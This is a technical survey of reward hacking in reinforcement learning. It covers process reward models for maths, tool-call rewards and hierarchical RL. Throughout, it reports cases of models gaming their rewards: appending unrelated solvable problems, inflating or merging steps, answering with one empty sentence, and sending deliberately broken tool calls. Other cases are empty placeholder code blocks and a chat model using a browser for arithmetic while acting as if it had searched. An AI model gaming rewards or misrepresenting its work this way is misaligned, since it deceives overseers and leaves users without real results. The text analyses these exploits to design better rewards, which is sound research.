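In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) give the most complete comparison of rules. They first trained PRMs without known answers. A larger model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. Before using these PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they taught it to put every step between a pair of tags so that the PRM could find the steps. They then trained it with GRPO, in groups of 16 solutions per problem.

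The PRM marks each step correct or incorrect and ends with a verdict y on the whole solution, which is 1 or 0. Rahman and colleagues tried four rewards:

- **The verdict alone.** The reward is y if the solution has the prescribed format, and zero otherwise.
- **The verdict and the share of correct steps.** If the PRM marks k of n steps correct, the reward is 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y, again only for solutions in the right format.
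- **Selective advantage.** The program computes the advantage from the verdict alone, then sets it to zero for correct steps in solutions with a negative advantage and for incorrect steps in the others.
- **Divided step rewards.** Each step earns +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. After normalisation, these rewards make up 20% of the advantage and the verdict makes up 80%.

Without the format rules, training on the verdict alone failed within 50 to 100 steps. The model attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about a walk, where the right answer was 204, and then multiplied a matrix by −½. The PRM scored the text as a whole and gave the full reward of 1. Benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero. Three format rules stopped this by requiring exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result, and nothing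 after the answer.

The second reward led to step inflation. A wrong solution with 3 of 4 steps correct gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and one with 19 of 20 correct gets 0.38. This 0.08 difference can matter even though a good verdict earns 0.6, because GRPO compares solutions only with others in the same group. If all 16 solutions in a group are wrong, and half get 0.30 and half 0.38, the mean is 0.34 and the standard deviation 0.04, so the longer solutions have an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. On hard problems, splitting steps may be the only thing the model can learn from the group.

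During training, the number of steps and the reward rose together. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to the same problem about number bases, one with 19 steps from training step 80 and one with 39 from training step 270. Both reach the correct answer, 70. In the later solution, nine steps do the work of two, and one of the nine consists only of the remark that 97 is "another number in base b". The later solution also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16. If the PRM marks that step wrong, the reward falls by 0.4/39, or about 0.01.

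Selective advantage has no term for the number of steps, but it produced even stronger inflation. The PRM had trouble checking long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. In a failed solution, only the steps marked wrong receive a penalty, so a single marked step means that a quarter of a four-step solution is penalized but only a fortieth of a forty-step one.

Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect, and the model began to put entire solutions inside a single pair of tags. *RL Tango* (2025) introduced this rule to remove any bias about the number of steps. For correct solutions, the division alone does remove it, since a one-step solution earns 1 and a four-step solution earns 0.25 for each step. Normalising the rewards brings the bias back. If a group contains just these two solutions, the five step rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation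 of 0.3. The single step then gets (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2, while each of the four gets −0.5. Each token receives the sum from its own step to the last, so the opening step of the four-step solution gets −2, although both solutions are correct. This happens because the program, as in PURE, subtracts an average once for every step.

| Reward | Accuracy | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 38% | None reported |
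| Verdict alone | 41.13% | Appended problems, without the format rules |
| Verdict and share of correct steps | Lowest of the four PRM rewards | Step inflation |
| Selective advantage | 44.0% | Step inflation, without step penalties |
| Divided step rewards | 41.19% | Single-step solutions, without step penalties |

The accuracies are averages over three benchmarks: MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Rahman and colleagues name the step penalties but do not define them, so it is hard to judge how much of the selective advantage result depends on them. The differences are also small. Each AIME has 30 problems, so one AIME problem changes the average by 1.1 points. Over six benchmarks, the verdict alone reached 47.4% and training on known answers reached 43.9%.

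Rewarding the verdict alone, without any step scores, worked about as well as the divided step rewards. Once the format rules were in place, the model could increase this reward only by getting a better verdict. Selective advantage scored about three points higher, equivalent to fewer than three AIME problems.

### When the model draws the boundaries

In all these cases, the model being scored determines where each step ends. In the cases with appended problems, it also determines where the solution ends. Even if a PRM scored every step correctly, the model could still gain by splitting one correct step into three when step scores are summed, or by using more correct steps to dilute a wrong one when they are averaged.

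This also happens outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to criticise answers. It was rewarded for recall, or how much of a human critique its own critiques covered, and it wrote too many critiques. A later version of the reward led it to repeat identical ones. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

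A fix that stops a model from gaining by one way of splitting its work into steps may fail to stop another, or even encourage it. The table compares the rules on two exploits, assuming the reward for the final answer stays the same.

| Rule | Adding filler that scores well | Writing everything as one step |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains with every step | Loses |
| Average | Gains if the filler beats the average | Gains if the PRM overlooks weak steps |
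| Minimum | No gain | Gains if the PRM overlooks the weakest step |
| Clip | No gain | Gains, because several penalties become one |
| Delta | No gain in the total | Loses the first step's score |

With a threshold of 0.7, for example, Clip gives the five-step solution a total penalty of 1.0 and the same work in one step a penalty of only 0.2. Gao and colleagues set the reward for a correct answer at 5, which makes this difference less important, but a model that rarely finds the answer could still learn to merge its steps. Merging may also help because PRM scores depend partly on length. *CoLD* (2025) tries to estimate the effect of length and subtract it from the score.

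Delta has two weaknesses. The total equals the first step's score, so a bland opening that scores well earns almost the full amount. The last step's own score does not count, so the tokens of an extra step scored 0.9 get 0.9 more credit if another step follows than if the solution ends there. Neither gain grows with the length of the solution, and both are small compared with a reward of 5.

Format rules have a narrower effect. They stopped the model from appending problems, but the reward that led to step inflation already included these rules, and a solution with 39 steps can satisfy them as easily as one with 19. Using a fixed rule to divide solutions into steps doesn't help much either. A program that started a new step every 100 tokens would prevent single-step solutions, but if the reward is the sum of the step scores, the model could still increase it by writing more.

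A more robust approach is to score the whole solution so far, instead of the latest step, and reward only changes in that score. In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each unfinished solution with a reference solution and rates its progress. Each segment after the first gets the new rating minus the previous one, so filler that leaves the rating unchanged gets no reward. The first segment gets its own rating minus the final one, so the segment rewards of every solution add up to zero. A model cannot raise this total by cutting its text differently, but it can avoid the negative rewards by writing its solution as a single segment, which always gets zero.

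*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards each step only for the amount it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the previous highest level. The rewards add up to the highest confidence minus the starting confidence. Splitting a useful step divides its reward without increasing the total, and merging steps doesn't increase it either. A model that loses confidence and regains it earns nothing for the recovery. But the method requires knowing the correct answer, and it doesn't reduce the reward if a later step ruins the solution.

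Designers can also stop rewarding steps once the model has learned enough from them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing model with rewards for good intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the model continued to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced this problem. The average score on the first three task types was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the process reward added little to the final result.

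## How can a model gain with steps that look right but do no work?

Even a rule that removes every advantage of splitting, merging or padding relies on each step's score. If a process reward model (PRM) gives worthless steps high scores, a policy can earn more by writing them, however the program counts steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) investigated this by editing finished solutions, searching for text that raises scores, and training a small model against two PRMs.

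The PRMs they chose measure different things. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which comes in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimates at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, and its estimate at the last step is the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is the reward.

### Edited solutions and added text

For the first test, the language model GPT-4o altered solutions in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording or the order within a step, so the score should have stayed the same. The other four should have lowered it. For example, one inserted an unfounded assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20, and another changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched it. The table shows the average change in the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

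| Edit | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The wording barely affected either PRM's scores, but both PRMs also missed many faults. The Skywork PRM lowered its score by only 0.15 for an unfounded assumption, and the Qwen PRM scored solutions nearly as highly without the question as with it. It is unclear which PRM handles a different question better, because the paper's text describes Skywork as reliable here and Qwen as largely insensitive, while the averages in its table suggest the opposite.

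Tiwari and colleagues then used an optimisation program to find short texts that raise the scores of wrong solutions. The best text for the smaller Skywork PRM also raised the average score of solutions to other problems, from 0.305 to 0.924. With the same method, the average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 for the larger Skywork PRM and fell from 0.287 to 0.245 for the Qwen PRM. Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step probably helps Qwen, because added text can then raise the score only by changing the score of the wrong step.

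### High rewards, almost no correct answers

The third test trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. Skywork's score is meant to estimate the probability of success, so by the end it was on average at least 20 times too high.

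With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model came to answer every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM had been the most resistant to the search for added text, yet it failed fastest in training. During training, the policy could omit the wrong solution, which the search had to keep.

The PRMs in these runs gave high rewards for worthless text, but the runs do not show how much a better scorer would have taught the model. The two 2024 AIME exams have 30 problems in total, so 3–4% accuracy is about one problem, and the rest may have been too hard for such a small model. Even a perfect scorer can teach a model little about correct answers if the model almost never produces one. A run rewarded with the known answers would have settled this, but Tiwari and colleagues do not report one.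 Gao and colleagues' run with summed scores is better evidence that a PRM can damage a working model, because it cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

### How much of the gain was style?

To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The solutions were to problems from AIME 2025, which the model had not been trained on. If the reward came from the reasoning, rewording the solutions should not have changed the reward.

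| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the reward to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style.

Reward hacking could account for nearly all of the gain, so the 43% that rewording removed is not an estimate of its share. The other 57% survived rewording, but a wrong argument survives rewording too, and the model solved almost none of its practice problems.

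The figure also lacks a control, because Tiwari and colleagues do not report how rewording affects the untrained model's solutions. If rewording lowered those solutions' average by 0.05, from 0.246 to 0.196, the gain measured on reworded solutions would be 0.472 − 0.196 = 0.276, and the share due to style would fall to (0.395 − 0.276) / 0.395, or 30%.

A difference in scorers may help explain why the PRMs ignored wording in the editing test when wording earned so much reward in training. The editing test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, while the training run used the smaller Skywork PRM, which was much easier to fool with added text.

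Both results could still hold for a single scorer. The editing test measures the average effect of rewordings that nobody selected for their scores, while training favours the wordings that score best. Suppose rewording a solution changes its score by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, about the spread in the editing test. The best of 16 rewordings will then score about 0.09 higher on average. As with step inflation, GRPO can turn such small differences into full-sized advantages when every answer in a group is wrong. The next update starts from the favoured wording, so small gains can accumulate. A scorer can therefore pass a test on ordinary solutions and still reward style heavily after a few hundred updates.

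### Why looking only for errors rewards saying nothing

The one-sentence answers have a simpler explanation. An opening sentence makes no mathematical claim, so a scorer that looks only for errors should not mark it down. Every real step risks a low score. If the PRM independently flags one real step in ten, an attempt with ten steps has a 35% chance of avoiding any flags, while an attempt that stops after the opening sentence is never flagged.

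Adding a reward for correct answers does not necessarily solve this. Suppose an attempt without a flag earns 1, any other attempt earns 0, and the model finds the right answer 3% of the time. For attempts to earn more on average than the opening sentence, the extra reward for a correct answer must exceed 0.65 / 0.03, or about 22. Rewarding error-free steps only when the final answer is correct works better here, because the opening sentence then earns nothing. But a model that never finds the answer then gets no reward for partial progress.

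Whether a PRM rewards empty steps also depends on what it learned to predict. The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes labels for a step's local correctness from labels for its expected contribution to the final answer. The empty opening is perfect by the first standard, but by the second it should score no higher than the model's chance of solving the problem from there, which was at most a few percent in this case. Skywork's PRM uses the second standard, yet training still produced text that it overrated. The second standard removes the incentive to write empty steps only if the PRM's estimates are accurate.

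Almost empty answers also appeared in the PURE experiments. A rule that every solution must contain an answer, like the format rules in ScalePRM, would stop a model from writing only an opening sentence, but the model could still add a guess, which the PRM would then have to detect as unsupported.

Composer, a coding model made by the code editor company Cursor, learned to avoid penalties in a similar way. Cursor trains Composer on how real users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and that it received no penalty for code it did not write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This behavior is hard to spot in a single conversation because a clarifying question is often the right response. Cursor noticed it by monitoring how often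 the model edited code, and then changed the reward.

Composer also learned to send deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A tool call is a request to an outside program, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so they never received a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, an attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A discarded example counts as zero, so a broken call was the better choice on harder tasks. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

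### Tool calls that earn reward without helping

Designers often reward tool calls directly, because a model that has never used a tool will rarely learn that it is useful from rewards for final answers alone. Rewards given for each turn in which the model searches, calculates or runs code are called turn-level rewards. A tool call, like a well-written step, can look sensible but contribute nothing to the answer.

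Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme case in *One Policy Is Enough*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, each with a reference list of tool calls (3.15 on average). In one run, they rewarded recall, the share of reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question. About half were to a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it never gave an answer. Its recall for the tools on the list was 98%, but only 20% of its calls matched the list.

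Under this reward, every new call was a free chance to match something on the list, and stopping to answer earned nothing. The remedy was to reward the F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of the model's calls that match:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that makes all 3 reference calls and 15 others has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/18, so its F1 score is 0.29. If it makes only the 3 reference calls, its F1 score is 1. In all three runs with a precision term, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished.

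The same change made the reward useful. With an F1 score that also checks arguments, the share of correct answers rose from 54% to 60%, although the reward did not depend on the answers. But better matching of the reference calls does not guarantee more correct answers. When Dariani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked examples and then with this reward, the second stage raised its F1 score for choosing tools from 94.75% to 95.93% but lowered its share of correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%, or 11 fewer out of 200 questions.

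*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also found that rewarding coverage of the reference calls encourages extra calls. Its reward subtracts a penalty for calls beyond a budget that grows with the length of the reference list. Without this penalty, the combined result on three benchmarks fell by about 9 points.

Rewarding individual actions can have the same effect when there is no reference list. *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford student project by Wheeler and Lofwall, describes a small controller trained to decide when a fixed language model should take actions such as running tests. With a reward that took costs into account, test runs made up 8% of the controller's actions, and episodes averaged 5.2 steps. With a reward for intermediate progress, those figures rose to 31% and 14.5 steps. The controller also chose to finish in only 4% of its actions,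 down from 19%, and passed none of the held-out tasks in any of five runs. Careful programmers run tests too, so no single test run would look suspicious.

A penalty for extra calls can also make a model stop using a tool. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer alone leaves needless calls unpunished, so some designers add a reward for efficiency. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that could write code to crop and enlarge scientific images. Its efficiency score was 1 for zero calls or one call and fell with each further call. The model stopped using the tool entirely, which kept that score at 1 and avoided a separate check on whether the crop showed the right part of the image.

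The designers then set the efficiency score for zero calls to 0 and added a bonus for any call. If the other scores are perfect, a correct answer now gets a reward of 0.8 without the tool, 1.0 with one call and 0.9 with the maximum of eight. The model stopped avoiding the tool, but a call raises the reward even when the model could have read the image without one.

### Paying for a call only when the answer is right

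An obvious remedy is to withhold the bonus for a tool call when the final answer is wrong. The image-reasoning model *DeepEyes* (2025) used such a bonus, which *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out as follows:

reward = answer score + format score + bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer is correct and the model made at least one call, and 0 otherwise. Repeated calls without an answer earn no bonus, so this rule would have removed the incentive behind the 18 calls per chemistry question.

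But the rule does not check whether the call helped. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first trained a model without a bonus. Its code often failed to run, and it gradually stopped writing code and answered directly. They then added the bonus from DeepEyes. The model wrote working code at first, but later wrote exactly one code block per question, typically containing only placeholder comments that did nothing. On a question that the model can answer without code, an empty block raises the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2, leaving aside the format score.

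In other experiments, conditional bonuses led to more tool calls, but there was little evidence that the calls were better. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), the DeepEyes bonus quickly increased tool use, but raising tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) used a much smaller bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool to crop and enlarge images. This bonus increased both the number of errors the tool corrected and the number it caused.

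Hong and colleagues eventually dropped the bonus. They first trained the model on examples in which working code led to a correct answer, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and format only. The resulting model scored 28.3% on their own benchmark, up from 22.3% for the starting model. The bonus was meant to get the model to use tools at all, and the examples achieved this without adding a reward for tool use that the model could exploit. *MUA-RL* (2025) likewise rewards only the completed task, partly so that a model cannot gain reward from the form of its calls.

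Another approach is to estimate whether the call made a difference. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, trained a search agent that can ask for feedback in the middle of a search. For each question, the program compares the success rate of runs that asked with that of runs that did not. If 3 of 4 runs succeed with feedback and 1 of 4 without it, the difference u is 0.5. The reward for a run is

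R = r + βcu − γ × (requests after the first)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, c is 1 if the run asked for feedback and 0 otherwise, and β and γ are fixed weights. If the agent answers an easy question correctly with or without feedback, u is zero and an empty request earns nothing. This closes the gap that the placeholder comments exploited.

The agent decides when to ask for feedback, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. If it asks mostly when a search is going badly, those runs may fail more often even if the feedback helps. The full method answered 52.5% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for ordinary GRPO. It also trained the feedback and changed how credit is divided within a run, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the reward rule.

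In *Spurious Tool Use*, another language model judges whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not have answered correctly without the tool. The reward penalises unnecessary calls but gives no bonus for necessary ones, so extra calls cannot raise it. The judge receives the question, the type of tool and the tool's input, but not what the model did with the result, so it can recognise a pointless web search for a mathematics problem but cannot detect when the model ignored the result of a useful search.

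Tool calls that only look like research also occur in widely used products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. With the later GPT-5.4, this happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses. OpenAI's researchers had predicted 1.7 per 100,000 from simulated conversations, before looking at the real figures.

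## Why do learned hierarchies collapse into trivial ones?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the upper and lower levels each need a reward, so the designer has to reward parts of the task as well as the whole. Some hierarchies fail because the lower level earns its reward without helping the task. Others fail without benefiting either level, because the hierarchy ends up doing what a single policy would have done.

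### What each level earns

An option has a policy, a stopping rule and a set of states in which it can start. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with one option per room, where each option ends at the door to the next room. The upper level picks an option, the option runs until it stops, and the upper level picks again. In early work, programmers often wrote the options by hand. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn the options, their stopping rules and the choice between them together, using only the task reward.

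In other designs, a manager sets subgoals and rewards a worker for reaching them. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, trace this idea to the "feudal" reinforcement learning that Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1993. A later version is HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested on simulated four-legged robots called ants. At regular intervals, HIRO's manager chooses a change g that it wants in the positions of the ant's body and limbs. The worker's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is minus the remaining distance to that target:

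r = −‖s + g − s′‖

The manager's reward is the task reward collected in the meantime.

In MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into a hierarchy of subtasks. In the main example in Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), a taxi has to pick up a passenger and then deliver them, and both subtasks use a third one for driving to a given place. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. Each subtask learns from the rewards that arrive while it runs, plus a pseudo-reward that depends on the state in which it ends. Dietterich usually set the pseudo-reward to 0 for the intended ending and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for any other.

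| Design | Reward of the upper level | Reward of the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Option-critic | Task reward | Task reward |
| HIRO | Task reward | Closeness to the subgoal |
| MAXQ | Task reward | Task reward during the subtask, plus a pseudo-reward for how it ends |

### The nearest door is not always the best one

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for a hierarchy. A hierarchically optimal policy gets the most reward on the whole task among all policies that fit the hierarchy. A recursively optimal policy solves each subtask as well as possible without regard to the larger task, given how it solves the subtasks below.

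Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and walk to a goal outside. Each move incurs a penalty of 1, and the hierarchy has two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal".

| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the robot to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

The worker that handles "leave the room" earns −3 at door A and −5 at door B, so it learns to use door A, and the robot takes 13 steps. This policy is recursively optimal, but the hierarchically optimal policy uses door B and takes 9 steps.

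An extra reward at door B can fix this. From this starting point, any bonus above 2 makes door B the better choice for the worker. A bonus of 6, the difference between the two remaining distances, leads to the right choice from every starting point. Other values can make the robot take the longer route. With a bonus of 3, a robot that starts 2 steps from door A and 6 from door B still leaves through A and takes 12 steps instead of 10. With a bonus of 10, a robot that starts 1 step from A and 9 from B walks all the way to B and takes 13 steps instead of 11.

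The right bonus comes from the value of the rest of the route, much like the ideal potential in reward shaping. In Dietterich's two-door maze, these values are −2 and −6, and using them as pseudo-rewards makes the recursively optimal policy the best one overall. But the programmer has to know them. Dietterich describes a 1995 algorithm by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves the hierarchy, corrects the guesses and repeats. It finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but not always faster than solving the undivided problem.

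Another repair is to replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, one for each door, so that the upper level chooses the door. This works because the upper level's reward covers the whole route. Andersen, Vrancx and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations*, similarly reward each worker for reaching a single subgoal as quickly as possible. They argue that this produces the best overall behaviour if the task gives rewards only at subgoals. If the task also penalised crossing a wet floor, for example, a worker rewarded only for speed would ignore the penalty.

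Dietterich accepted the weaker, recursive kind of optimality because it lets the agent solve a subtask without knowing what comes next. The taxi can learn to drive to a place once and use that skill both to fetch and to deliver passengers. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a designer can make a subtask depend on context again, where that matters, by giving it the relevant information as an input. The agent then has more cases to learn.

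Choosing door A is a mild form of reward hacking. The worker maximizes its reward on a badly specified subtask, but the robot still reaches the goal. Dietterich also describes a much worse case, in which the goal is in the right-hand room and the subtask for that room ends successfully when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. The rule looks natural because the subtask for the left-hand room also ends at a door. But from most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the worker leaves the room. The upper level can only send the robot back in, and the robot goes back and forth forever. This is clearly reward hacking, because both subtasks keep ending successfully while the task is never completed, although only the lower level benefits. The problem is fixed if the right-hand subtask counts as successful only when the robot reaches the goal.

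### Options that last one step

Learned options can fail even when the reward is correct. Johnson and Weitzenfeld describe two ways the option-critic method degenerates. Either every option shrinks to a single action, or one option never stops and covers the entire task. In both cases, the agent behaves like one without a hierarchy. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained option-critic agents on Atari games and found that, without a countermeasure, the probability of an option stopping at each step quickly rose to 100%.

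The task reward does not prevent this collapse. Harb et al. and Klissarov et al. both point out that an agent can always behave optimally without options, by choosing one action at a time. A hierarchy of one-step options can therefore earn as much reward as any other.

The learning rule can also push options towards stopping. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, the rule compares the value of continuing the current option, Q, with the expected value of letting the upper level choose again, V. The update makes stopping less likely if Q − V is positive and more likely if it is negative. If the upper level always picks the option with the highest estimated value, choosing again gives an estimated value at least as high as continuing, so Q − V is never positive and the update can only make stopping more likely. In practice, the upper level sometimes picks at random,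 which gives the best option a small advantage over a new choice, but errors in the estimates can easily outweigh that advantage.

The task reward does not discourage a single option from taking over if that option's network can learn the whole task. An option that is slightly better early on may also be chosen more often, and so get more training than the others.

Neither collapse is reward hacking, because the agent gains no reward from it. The agent may even perform the task well, but the designers lose the benefit of having a hierarchy.

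### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues' remedy is a deliberation cost η, which the agent pays whenever an option stops. They justify it by the computation needed to choose a new option. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of η = 0.02 for ending an option, a one-step option is penalized 0.02 per step, while an option that continues with probability 0.9 is penalized about 0.002. The learning rule adds η to Q − V, the value of continuing minus the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth 9.99 and choosing again is worth 10.00, adding η changes the result from −0.01 to +0.01, so the option tends to continue. It tends to end only when choosing again is worth at least η more than continuing.

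The table shows final game scores for one version of the switching penalty, in which the agent considers the penalty for the current switch but not for later ones.

| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In Amidar, where the player moves through a grid of paths, the options now ended mostly at intersections, where the player has to choose a path. But the switching cost has to suit the game. A cost of 0.03 did worse than 0.02 in all four games, and Harb and colleagues note that games with many large rewards need a higher cost. When the agent also considered the cost of later switches, scores varied erratically with the cost setting. In Hero, the score was 0 with a cost of 0.005 and 19,745 with a cost of 0.03.

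*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) shows that longer options are not necessarily better. It compares several costs in a maze of four connected rooms, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Every method reached the goal in all test episodes, but route lengths varied.

| Cost | Average option length | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
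| Fixed, 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Lower for longer-lasting options | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Based on the value of the alternatives | 3.0 | 19.1 |

The penalty that shrinks the longer an option runs produced the longest options and by far the longest routes. This looks more like reward hacking, because the agent can reduce its penalty by continuing an option that is no longer useful. But Ammoura and colleagues report the task reward and not the penalties, so we cannot tell whether the agent earned more total reward or simply learned badly.

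The last row is Ammoura and colleagues' own method. It penalises stopping an option according to how much more that option is worth than the best alternative, and applies no penalty if an alternative is at least as good. Ammoura and colleagues train the network that predicts this penalty on the difference in value, not on the agent's return. They explain that the return with the penalty is the return without it minus the expected penalties, so a learner that could adjust the penalty to maximise its return would set it to zero. This would be a very direct form of reward hacking, since the learner would raise its score by removing its own penalty, without changing what it does.

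The method also adapted faster when the task changed. In a game where the agent steers a ball past obstacles, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, the agent reached the new goal 52% of the time with this method, 18% with a fixed cost, and 15% with the duration-based cost. Results varied widely between runs, however.

### A hierarchy that did not collapse

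In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) report that their method, SOL, did not collapse to one-step options, even without a switching cost. Its upper level chooses an option and how long to run it, which can be any power of two from 1 to 128 steps. It earns the task reward collected during that time, while each option has its own reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, one option earns reward for raising the game score and another for raising the character's health.

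They explain the result by noting that different option lengths can earn the same reward. If running an option for eight steps is best, then running it once for eight steps, twice for four or eight times for one earns the same reward, apart from discounting. The upper level also receives an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping its choices varied, which encourages it to use all these lengths equally often. Choosing equally often among the eight available lengths would give an average of about 32 steps.

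This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of their ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of the method) removes the entropy bonus. The bonus also cannot be the full explanation, since the upper level clearly learned to prefer certain lengths. In a small game called TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps to collect gold worth 1 point per piece and can leave by a staircase for 20 points. The best plan is to collect gold for 16 steps, which gives 8 pieces, and then walk 24 steps to the stairs. SOL chose 16 steps for its gold option and scored close to the maximum of 28, while the other agents scored 20 to 23.

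Separate rewards also kept the options from becoming copies of each other. The score option gained points and lost health, while the health option recovered health and gained fewer points. A version trained on the task reward alone did no better than agents without a hierarchy.

Rewarding the whole agent for health would work poorly, because it discourages fighting and exploring. Adding a health term to the reward of an agent without a hierarchy did not improve its NetHack score. In SOL, the same reward was useful because the upper level, which was rewarded only for the score, decided when to run the health option. It chose that option more often when health was low.

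### Subgoals the worker cannot reach

When a manager and a worker learn at the same time, the manager's old experience becomes misleading. Suppose the manager once set the subgoal of moving an ant four metres east, and the untrained worker moved it only one. In the stored experience, that subgoal still leads to a one-metre move, but the improved worker would now cover all four.

HIRO relabels such records by replacing the old subgoal with the one that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions. In this example, that is probably "one metre east". HIRO chooses from ten candidates: the original subgoal, the movement that took place, and eight random variations on that movement.

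With this correction, HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze and 66% of attempts at a task where the ant has to push a block into a chasm to cross it. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress. Training without the correction worked quite well on easier tasks but fell behind on harder ones. Outdated records are a learning problem rather than reward hacking, since no level gains reward from them.

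HAC, the method in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017), relabels differently. It gives the worker at most H actions to reach a subgoal. If the manager sets state A as the subgoal and the worker ends up in state B, HAC records the attempt as if the manager had chosen B. The manager can then learn which subgoals lead to the goal before the worker can reach them reliably.

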